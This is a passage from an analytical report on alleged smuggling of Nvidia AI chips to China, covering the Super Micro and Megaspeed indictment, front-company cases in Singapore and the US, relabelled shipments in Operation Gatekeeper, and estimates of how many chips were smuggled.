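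Inquisitr gives the fullest account of the new evidence. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, but Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao to get it servers. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not become a customer because it could not pass the compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

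Megaspeed is probably not Company-1, because it was on hold from February and, by Sun's account, was not a customer, while Company-1 was receiving servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars in April and May. The order for Megaspeed may be separate from the $2.5 billion, which covers only what Company-1 bought. At $300,000 to $500,000 each, 1,000 servers would cost $300 million to $500 million, but it is unclear from reports of the indictment how many of them the Japanese company ordered or received.

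Prosecutors quote exchanges between Liaw and Shao. Around 1 April 2025, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In July he told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for some Nvidia servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June. If each server held eight GPUs, 256 servers would contain 2,048 GPUs, the number DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. In October Liaw sent Shao a screenshot of a *New York Times* article about whether China was buying banned chips through Megaspeed, and Shao replied with a crying emoji.

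The message about the Japanese company is the most damaging to Liaw, because it suggests that he knew an order was in a false name. His lawyers might reply that he was avoiding an internal hold at Super Micro, which is not in itself a federal crime. A sale to a Singaporean cloud company could also have been lawful in 2025, even if the company rented the servers to Chinese customers. To convict Liaw of an export offence, prosecutors need to show that he knew the servers were going to China, or to a buyer that needed a licence for some other reason. The alleged messages about delivery locations in China would be better evidence that he knew, if he wrote or read them.

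Prosecutors also stress links to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), and Megaspeed's customers allegedly included a conglomerate with military ties. These links support Moolenaar and Alperovitch's view that smuggled chips could reach the Chinese armed forces, but they don't prove that any did, or that Shao's company received servers. "Ties" is also vague, since even Tencent, best known for games and a messaging app, is on the Pentagon's list.

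Megaspeed has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled chips, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). The indictment refers several times to an "Owner-1" who appears to match the description of Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025. It does not name her or accuse her of a crime.

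### Super Micro's response

Super Micro said in March that it was cooperating fully with the investigation and that the alleged conduct broke its own policies. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote a week later that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the individuals had deceived the company. Liaw resigned from the board, and Super Micro cut ties with all three men. It also appointed an acting head of compliance. In April its independent directors opened an inquiry into the alleged scheme and the company's overall trade compliance, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners.

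Much of the indictment supports Liang's account. The compliance team held up shipments to Company-1, began audits, and refused to accept Megaspeed. Prosecutors say the false papers and the replicas in August were meant to deceive that team. A company whose leaders had all approved of the scheme would not have needed such an elaborate deception.

On the other hand, Liaw, a founder and director who ran business development, was one of the company's leaders. Company-1 was also too large a customer to overlook. Super Micro's sales in the two financial years to June 2025 were about $37 billion, so purchases of $2.5 billion over roughly the same period would be about 7% of sales. According to Constantin's paraphrase, Super Micro said in August that its "current" senior leaders had not known about the scheme, which doesn't cover anyone who had already left, including Liaw.

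The decision not to charge Super Micro does not clear it. A company can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said in March that the defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues", and the revenue from Company-1 went to Super Micro. Prosecutors often decline to charge a company that cooperates, or settle with it later. The Commerce Department could also seek a civil penalty.

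After Sun's plea, Super Micro repeated that it was not a defendant and said that the case had not affected its operations.

### Nvidia's response

Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part in the scheme. Two days before the new indictment, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

Huang had told the Senate Banking Committee a few days earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and he promised to "get to the bottom" of whether it had. He also argued that Nvidia could do little about diversion because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

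That is a reasonable description of the alleged sales through Super Micro. Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, which sold servers to Company-1. Company-1 then passed the servers to brokers and their Chinese customers. Nvidia had no contract with Company-1 or anyone after it, and the fraud was meant to deceive even Super Micro, which was closer to the buyer.

The argument is much weaker for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had reviewed it directly as a prospective customer. A House committee released testimony on 7 December in which Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, said Megaspeed's lack of revenue and unclear ownership had raised no serious concerns in that review. A lack of revenue is not unusual for a new cloud company. The unclear ownership should have worried Nvidia more, because it could not be sure a sale was legal without knowing whether the buyer had a Chinese parent.

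Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro had put the company on hold. Huang said Nvidia stopped because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, according to an earlier Fortune report that Oreskovic cites. The refusal is not proof of smuggling, but it is hard to explain innocently, and Nvidia could have collected this kind of evidence sooner.

The government should check Nvidia's account of Megaspeed against shipping records and messages instead of relying on Huang's word.

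## Front companies and false buyers in other cases

Prosecutors say a director of Super Micro arranged orders for smugglers, but few smugglers can get such help from a manufacturer. Others have to persuade a seller that a legitimate customer wants the chips, often by using a front company. The House Select Committee on the CCP listed four such cases in its report for the April hearing. The defendants allegedly bought chips through a real estate firm in Florida, an exporter near Los Angeles, two companies in Thailand and several in Singapore.

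### How a false buyer gets chips

A front company needs a registered name, an address, a bank account and a plausible reason to buy GPUs. It orders the chips and names itself or a third party as the end user, often in a country where the sale needs no licence.

Whom a front company has to deceive depends on where it is based. A foreign front has to deceive the supplier, who is arranging an export and will want to know where the servers are going. An American front can buy from another American company in a domestic sale, then ship the chips abroad itself and give US customs a false destination. The seller may never see the shipping papers.

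Until recently, Southeast Asia was a convenient false destination. Prosecutors in the Los Angeles case said exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require licences at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). When BIS began requiring licences for five countries in November 2026, it exempted buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS will have to check carefully who claims that exemption, because two of the four cases involve American fronts.

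### What sellers have to check

BIS generally lets a seller rely on what the buyer says if nothing about the order looks suspicious. If there is a red flag, the seller must look into it and should not ship without a satisfactory explanation or a licence. Avoiding the question doesn't protect the seller, because "knowledge" under the regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask.

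BIS's general list of red flags is older than the controls on AI chips. It includes these:

- The buyer is reluctant to explain what the goods are for.
- The goods don't fit the buyer's line of business. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.
- The buyer has little or no business background.
- The buyer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
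- The final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others.
- The shipping route is unusual for the product and the destination.

In May 2025 BIS also advised sellers of AI chips to check a new customer's date of incorporation and ownership, and to ask whether the data centre has the power and cooling to run the equipment. A company founded after October 2022 deserves extra attention, because its owners may have set it up to get around the controls.

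*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says that BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. That is roughly what BIS now wants from chip sellers, but the general rule is weaker, since a seller who sees no red flag normally has no duty to investigate the buyer's story.

### The Singapore companies

The Singapore case probably involves more equipment than the other three. It began with an anonymous tip that servers containing Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia. Police raided 22 sites in February 2025 and arrested nine people. On 27 February, prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, who are Singaporean, and Li Ming, a Chinese national.

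The committee named only one company, Luxuriate Your Life, which it called a shell company and a false end user. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) says that Li controlled the company and twice lied to Super Micro in November 2023. He allegedly claimed that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others, and that he worked for it.

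Later charges suggest this was the smaller part of the case. Wei, Woon and a third executive, Jenny Lim, held senior positions in the Aperia group of companies. Police say that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it ordered. Lim was chief financial officer of Aperia International, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Prosecutors charged her two weeks before the House hearing.

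On 13 November 2026, Singapore prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Two companies where he was a senior officer, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Shi's charges concern money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

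If the figure is right, it is strong evidence against Aperia, because the company could not be the end user of servers it had passed to other companies. Its executives could argue that they meant to keep the equipment and changed their minds, but that is hard to believe for 41 transactions.

In March 2025, prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million, according to The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). If that sum covered the same 917 servers, each cost about $425,000, a normal price for a machine with eight advanced GPUs. At eight per server, the total would be about 7,300 GPUs. But the two figures come from different stages of the investigation and may not cover the same sales.

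The committee wrote that the servers were diverted to China, a stronger claim than Singapore's authorities have made. Preliminary investigations showed that Dell and Super Micro servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that Malaysia might not have been the final destination. It is reasonable to suspect that the servers went on to China, and Malay Mail (2025) linked the raids to suspected shipments there, but the published charges concern what the buyers told their suppliers.

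Singapore does not enforce American export controls as its own law. By charging fraud, prosecutors avoid having to prove where the servers ended up, and each charge still carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a criminal violation of the US export rules.

Police have barred the sale of a house worth S$55 million (about $43 million), which Wei allegedly bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds. The proceeds that police say they traced, roughly $29 million or 8% of the $390 million in transactions, give some idea of the profits. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei faces 11 charges in all.

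Singapore's government has disputed that the country is a major route for chips. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, said that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. Most of what Nvidia billed to customers there went elsewhere. But Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, so 1% would be about $1.3 billion. The alleged fraud could therefore account for a sizeable share of the advanced chips that entered the country.

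The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). By mid-November prosecutors had charged five people and six companies.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran a company called ALX Solutions in El Monte, near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested them in August 2025. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), prosecutors allege that the pair exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs and other technology to China without a licence from October 2022 to July 2025. The goods included Nvidia H100s, according to court documents described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

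ALX was founded shortly after the first controls on AI chips took effect. Investigators found at least 21 shipments from ALX to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. These recipients never paid ALX. It received money from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

The young company and the freight forwarders both match BIS's warning signs. As the exporter, ALX was supposed to investigate such signs in its own shipments. A supplier could look up when ALX was founded, but it would not normally know where ALX sent the chips or who paid for them.

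Banks were in a better position to notice the payments. In November 2023, BIS and the Treasury's financial crimes office asked American banks to watch for signs of export control evasion anywhere in the world. But a payment from a company other than the buyer can be innocent, such as when a parent company pays for a subsidiary's order.

Prosecutors say the phones that agents seized from Geng and Yang contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. These messages may be more damaging than the payments because they are much better evidence that the defendants acted willfully.

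The committee counted all 21 shipments as part of the scheme. The official announcement describes the contents of only one, from December 2024, which allegedly held controlled GPUs under a false label. The other shipments fit the same pattern, but the announcement does not specify how many chips they held or how many reached China.

### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor, a Florida company, never completed a property deal. It had a false address in a Tampa office building, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney there, called it "a complete front."

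Prosecutors announced charges against four men in November 2025. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford, Jing Chen was a Chinese citizen in Tampa on a student visa, and Brian Raymond had an electronics company in Alabama. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors accuse them of using fake contracts to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to fund the scheme.

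A property company that buys hundreds of AI chips should look suspicious to a seller. But prosecutors say Raymond supplied Janford with GPUs and was part of the conspiracy, and a list of red flags does not help when the seller already knows where the goods are going.

The four allegedly planned four exports:

| Goods | What happened |
|---|---|
| 400 A100s, in two exports | Reached China between October 2024 and January 2025 |
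| Ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s | Law enforcement stopped the export |
| 50 H200s | Law enforcement stopped the export |

Together, 400 A100s have about the same peak speed as 56 B200s, fewer than one rack of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would hold. The A100 was also more than four years old by then, but Chinese buyers were apparently still willing to pay for it. This supports Alperovitch's argument that smuggling reflects a real shortage.

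The $3.89 million would come to about $9,700 for each A100, a believable price, but it would not have covered the supercomputers and H200s as well. Either the buyers had paid only part of the price for those, or the money for them came from somewhere else.

### The orders from Thailand

The fourth case is the only one in which the sellers' checks are known to have worked. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta with conspiring to smuggle servers to China through Thailand. They allegedly began planning in May 2023.

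In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company, supposedly on behalf of a Thai buyer. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. In January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million as part payment.

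The order failed because of an email. The seller was about to conduct a compliance review, and English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the conversation. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China. It also found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email, and pointed out that American companies could not sell to end users headquartered in China.

The chipmaker then did its own review but could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through. In April 2024, English tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller, this time in the name of a second Thai company. He signed another end-user certificate, but that order failed too.

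This is encouraging evidence that sellers can stop a false buyer, though the buyer's clumsiness helped. English himself gave the seller Zheng's name. The seller had already accepted a $20 million deposit, and after the first order failed it was still willing to consider a second from the same man. A certificate cannot stop a buyer who is prepared to lie, but a false one can later help prosecutors show that the buyer knew which destination was forbidden.

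Prosecutors also have the defendants' text messages. When Kelly said the seller needed more details about English's company and its customers, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China and "millions of dollars in profits per order". Zheng told him, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and explained that it would attract the US government's attention.

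If each of the 600 controlled servers held eight GPUs, the first order was for 4,800 advanced chips, 12 times as many as Janford allegedly got to China. None of them left the seller. The committee correctly described the case as an attempt, but the $170 million involved should not count towards any total of smuggled goods.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Who ordered | Who paid | Route | What exposed it | Reached China? |
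|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | Not public | Singapore, Malaysia | Anonymous tip | Unknown |
| ALX Solutions | ALX | Companies in Hong Kong and China | Singapore, Malaysia | Shipping and payment records, then phones | Allegedly, number of chips not public |
| Janford Realtor | Janford | Senders in China | Malaysia, Thailand | Not public | Allegedly 400 A100s; two exports stopped |
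| Zheng, Kelly and English | English, for two Thai companies | English made a deposit | Thailand (planned) | Seller's and chipmaker's checks | No |

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in these cases. Sales to most buyers there don't require a licence, and the countries' busy ports and many real data centres make an order from there look ordinary. On 1 October 2026, after the hearing, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on allegations of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say those servers also went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork, as Uko (2026) reports in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

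In the ALX case, someone other than the stated buyer clearly paid. The Janford case is similar because the money came from China, but Janford itself may still have paid for the chips. The origin of English's deposit is not public. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse Li of helping someone get into another company's bank account, which Malay Mail connects to transactions involving Luxuriate Your Life. The suppliers might have seen nothing strange in any of these payments if the front collected the money first and then paid in its own name.

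The committee argued that exporters check too little because the law limits civil penalties so tightly. The four cases only partly support this. Dell, Super Micro and Asus allegedly accepted false statements from Aperia for 15 months, but Singapore's prosecutors treat the three companies as victims. In the Thai case, two companies gave up a $170 million sale. The STOP Shells Act, one of the committee's remedies, would probably not have helped. It covers subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and prosecutors have not publicly linked any of these fronts to a blacklisted company.

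The committee also claimed, incorrectly even for the cases on its own list, that violations were "growing larger, more sophisticated, and more brazen with each successive case". Janford's owners were arrested nine months after the Singapore raids, but the money wired to Janford was about 1% of the value of the Singapore transactions. The order of the arrests also doesn't reliably show when the smuggling happened. All four alleged schemes began between October 2022 and November 2023, and the Thai orders, last on the committee's list, were among the earliest.

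Prosecutors' announcements of the three American cases go no further than the arrests and first court appearances. On 1 December 2026 EconoTimes reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence across five American prosecutions, including the ALX and Janford cases. It did not say which defendants the judgments or the ruling involved, so it is unclear how far either case has advanced.

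### What the arrests leave out

Smugglers who write about their crimes in text messages are easier to catch, so these cases probably make smugglers look more careless than they are on average. A careful front might have a real office, some real customers and a data centre with a few working servers. The Aperia companies may have come closest to this, and police learned of that case from a tip rather than from a seller's checks.

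The same countries could recur partly because investigators look there. American agencies have long treated Singapore and Malaysia as transshipment points, so a freight forwarder there attracts more suspicion than one in a country without that reputation. Smugglers may also change routes. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

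The official announcements of these four cases do not name any Chinese company, laboratory or military unit that used the chips. Investigators can trace paperwork to a freight forwarder in Malaysia much more easily than they can trace a server into China. The cases therefore provide evidence of how chips leave the supply chain, but almost none about how much smuggled hardware helps the Chinese military or any particular AI developer.

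Chinese purchasing records include some sales that do not appear in American cases. C4ADS examined contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million. Regional resellers often handled the sales, and the chips were sometimes a small part of large orders for other equipment. One state institute bought four A100s, and a federal prosecutor would be unlikely to pursue a sale that small. Some of these chips may have entered China before the controls began, so the contracts are evidence of a resale market but do not prove smuggling.

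## Relabelled chips and misdeclared shipments

To export GPUs bought in the United States, a front company has to tell the government what it is shipping and where. In a Houston case called Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say smugglers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and declared the chips as adapters. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China one of the chip models involved.

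### What exporters declare

An exporter or its agent generally has to file an electronic declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. The exporter describes the goods and gives their value, final destination and recipient. It also states whether the export needs a licence and, for items on the Commerce Control List, gives the classification number. The agent is often a freight forwarder, which may know only what its customer has told it. Knowingly filing a false declaration is a federal crime.

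Customs officers open only a small share of outgoing shipments. The United States exports about $2 trillion worth of goods a year, and opening boxes delays lawful trade, so officers rely on declarations to choose what to examine. A shipment declared as H100s for Hong Kong, with no licence, would be easy to stop, but one declared as adapters for Canada looks like ordinary trade.

Advanced chips also take up little room. One shipment in the Gatekeeper papers had 30 units on three pallets. The units were apparently baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs. They would have been worth $5.4 million at $180,000 each, the price one defendant paid for H100 baseboards.

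### Hsu's orders

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT (2025) reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called this the first conviction for diverting AI technology.

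Hao Global had been inactive for a decade when it began buying chips, and it operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. It received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, close to the $53 million that Hsu paid for chips.

The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the orders from court papers. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million and told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Hsu's shipping papers described the goods as "Computer Servers", and a courier flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

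His next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired him $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards. The boards held 2,400 GPUs, two thirds of them H200s, and cost $55.6 million. This time he named a Thai AI company as the end user. In February, BIS agents in Atlanta stopped the first 32 baseboards, which had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Hsu then began using warehouses around New York City.

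Lenovo said it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied, and the court papers do not suggest that it took part in the scheme. Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that he could not export controlled products without a licence. But Lenovo's description fits the first order better than the second, which had a Thai end user, meaning the chips would leave the country.

The $160 million is the value of all the GPUs Hsu ordered, more than 7,000, but he paid for only about a third of the order. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, which is roughly 2,200 GPUs at his average price. Most of the rest probably never left Lenovo.

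### The New Jersey warehouse

In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), BIS special agent Christopher O'Neill alleges that Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a small technology company in Brooklyn, hired workers to visit warehouses and cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels reading "SANDKYAN". Agents could find no brand or company by that name. The workers, whom the smugglers called "engineers", got their instructions in an encrypted group chat of 20 to 30 members, whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses".

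From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company declared a series of exports to Canada that matched the false labels. O'Neill compared the declarations with what agents had found.

| | Declared | According to O'Neill |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | "Adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board" | Nvidia GPUs and baseboards |
| Destination | An air freight facility near Toronto's airport | China, including Hong Kong |
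| Exporter | A company in Colorado | No sign of a real business; the contact worked for a Shenzhen company |
| Licence | Not required | Required |

The GPUs would not have needed a licence if they had stayed in Canada. The smugglers presumably disguised them because repeated deliveries of expensive AI hardware to an airport depot would have raised questions about where it was going next. The declarations also left the classification number blank, which O'Neill regards as a sign of concealment. The blank field would not have stood out much on its own, because an exporter of real adapters could also leave it blank.

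Some of the goods may have gone to Hong Kong more directly. Agents found a March transport document that listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of three pallets of "adapter groups". Ordinary adapters can go to Hong Kong without a licence, so for this shipment the smugglers would have had to lie only about the contents.

On 10 May 2025, agents learned that a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, held GPUs bound for China. An undercover agent went there two days later and watched two workers cover the labels. One told him that the change was for "export purposes" and that they should not discuss it further. The next day, agents removed equipment worth more than $30 million.

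Most of that equipment probably came from suppliers other than Hsu, because nearly everything he had paid for reached China. Papers in the warehouse listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller of some goods and an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. O'Neill does not accuse either company of a crime.

The smugglers thought someone had stolen the chips. A person connected to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return them, on condition that a team could inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped assemble six inspectors. On 27 May they checked the chips in a government warehouse while agents watched on surveillance cameras. An associate then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. When the smugglers arrived with three trucks the next day, agents formally detained the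 goods.

In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), Tyler Fox, another BIS agent, alleges that Yuan then helped plan a false account of the customer to persuade BIS to release the equipment. Fox says Yuan had already agreed that the inspectors would not mention China. For a separate shipment, Yuan allegedly told an employee not to attach fake labels because they might look suspicious, and the employee removed Nvidia's labels without replacing them. If this account is accurate, it is good evidence that Yuan understood why the smugglers used false labels. Fox dates Yuan's involvement from about 21 May, after the raid, so news reports should not hold Yuan responsible for the whole $160 million.

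The case against Gong depends on what he knew about the destination. One worker told agents that Gong had never explained the purpose of the relabelling, which may help the defence. But Gong belonged to a second chat group whose name combined the Hong Kong company's name with the words "Equipment Label Changing Service". There is also no obvious lawful reason to hide the maker's name on new Nvidia hardware before exporting it.

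Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Gong faces up to 10 years in prison and Yuan up to 20. Hsu faces up to 10 years for smuggling, but he agreed to cooperate with prosecutors and could get a shorter sentence. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but it is unclear from public reports whether the sentencing took place.

### Prosecuting and licensing the same chip

The two announcements came on the same day. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) confirms the date of the Justice Department's announcement, and Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that Trump posted his decision on the H200 hours later. Ganjei had just described H100s and H200s as "the building blocks of AI superiority" and said that whoever controlled them would control AI.

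Trump's decision did not make the earlier exports legal. Courts judge an export by the rules in force when it happened, and in early 2025 nobody could send an H200 to China without a licence. Fox states in his complaint that neither Yuan nor the companies and known co-conspirators it describes had a licence or had applied for one. The same conduct would still be illegal under the January 2026 rule, which only made licences easier to get.

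The Supreme Court settled a very similar question in 1936, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation*. Prosecutors had accused the company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during an arms embargo, which President Franklin Roosevelt had since lifted. The court held that the government could still prosecute sales made while the embargo was in force.

Lawyers for one of the two men charged in Houston have nevertheless used the change of policy in his defence, arguing that records of Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove his innocence. In early June 2026 the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material on any presidential policy that affected enforcement in the case. He had indicated that he might dismiss the charges if they refused. The Justice Department replied that the communications were privileged.

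Hoyt reversed himself on 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin. He decided that prosecutors had met their obligations without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He also postponed the trial without setting a new date.

The innocence argument looks weak. Prosecutors must prove that Yuan acted willfully, but a decision that Trump announced in December could not have affected what Yuan believed in May. White House records would matter more if they showed that the administration had already relaxed the controls by May, but there is no public evidence that it had. Liz Cannon, who once supervised export control cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time.

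The policy change may have more influence on a jury's sympathies, or on the sentence if it convicts. Aaron Zelinsky, another former federal prosecutor, said the government was "sending mixed messages" about the importance of export controls.

Prosecutors' statements about the danger are harder to defend. By May 2026 BIS had approved sales to China of about 125 times as many chips of this class as Hsu had ordered. If the main risk is what the chips can do, the licensed ones are a much bigger problem. A better argument for prosecuting is that smuggled chips go to unknown users. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that a black market undermines the government's attempts to control who gets the chips, even if the government allows some sales. On this view, a licensing system needs penalties for people who avoid it. But the advantage of licensed sales is limited,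 because BIS has trouble checking on those buyers too.

The Wire China suggested that legal sales could also reduce smuggling by giving buyers another source. That would work only for chips that both governments allowed into China, which in 2026 excluded most H200s and the newer Blackwell chips.

### The California arrest of October 2026

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the 38-year-old owner of EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over servers that allegedly went to China. Lui is charged with smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money.

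The alleged method was simpler than the one in New Jersey. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui and others allegedly submitted documents that falsely named permitted end users and destinations. A smuggler with a believable recipient in Malaysia may not need to disguise the goods.

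EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. These payments would have looked less suspicious than those ALX Solutions received from China. But shipping companies are odd buyers for AI servers, and the companies may have been passing on someone else's money.

In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers. If each held eight GPUs, they would contain about 8,500 in total, several times as many as Hsu is thought to have got to China.

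Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". That would make the case unusual, since official announcements of the other American cases rarely identify who used the chips. But Bill Essayli, the lead federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said only that the servers went to China, and none of the three charges requires proof that the buyer was a government. Lui was due to appear in court on the afternoon of his arrest, and the charges remain allegations.

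## How many chips are smuggled

Moolenaar told the hearing that estimates of how many chips China had obtained illegally ranged from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. He named no source and no period. His range closely matches the one in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China, with a median of about 140,000. Their estimate covers only 2024, and smuggling probably grew in 2025.

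Two estimates from the spring of 2026 cover both years. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* appeared 13 days after the hearing. Both count chips in "H100-equivalents", calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
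|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimates that about 466,000 individual chips were smuggled, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. The top of Moolenaar's range was therefore close to the middle of the best estimate for the whole period, and "tens of thousands" was probably far too low by the time he spoke.

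### How the estimates were made

All three rely on Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a plausible range, and a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates a total. ChinaTalk's simulation did this 200,000 times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is, if the ranges were sensible.

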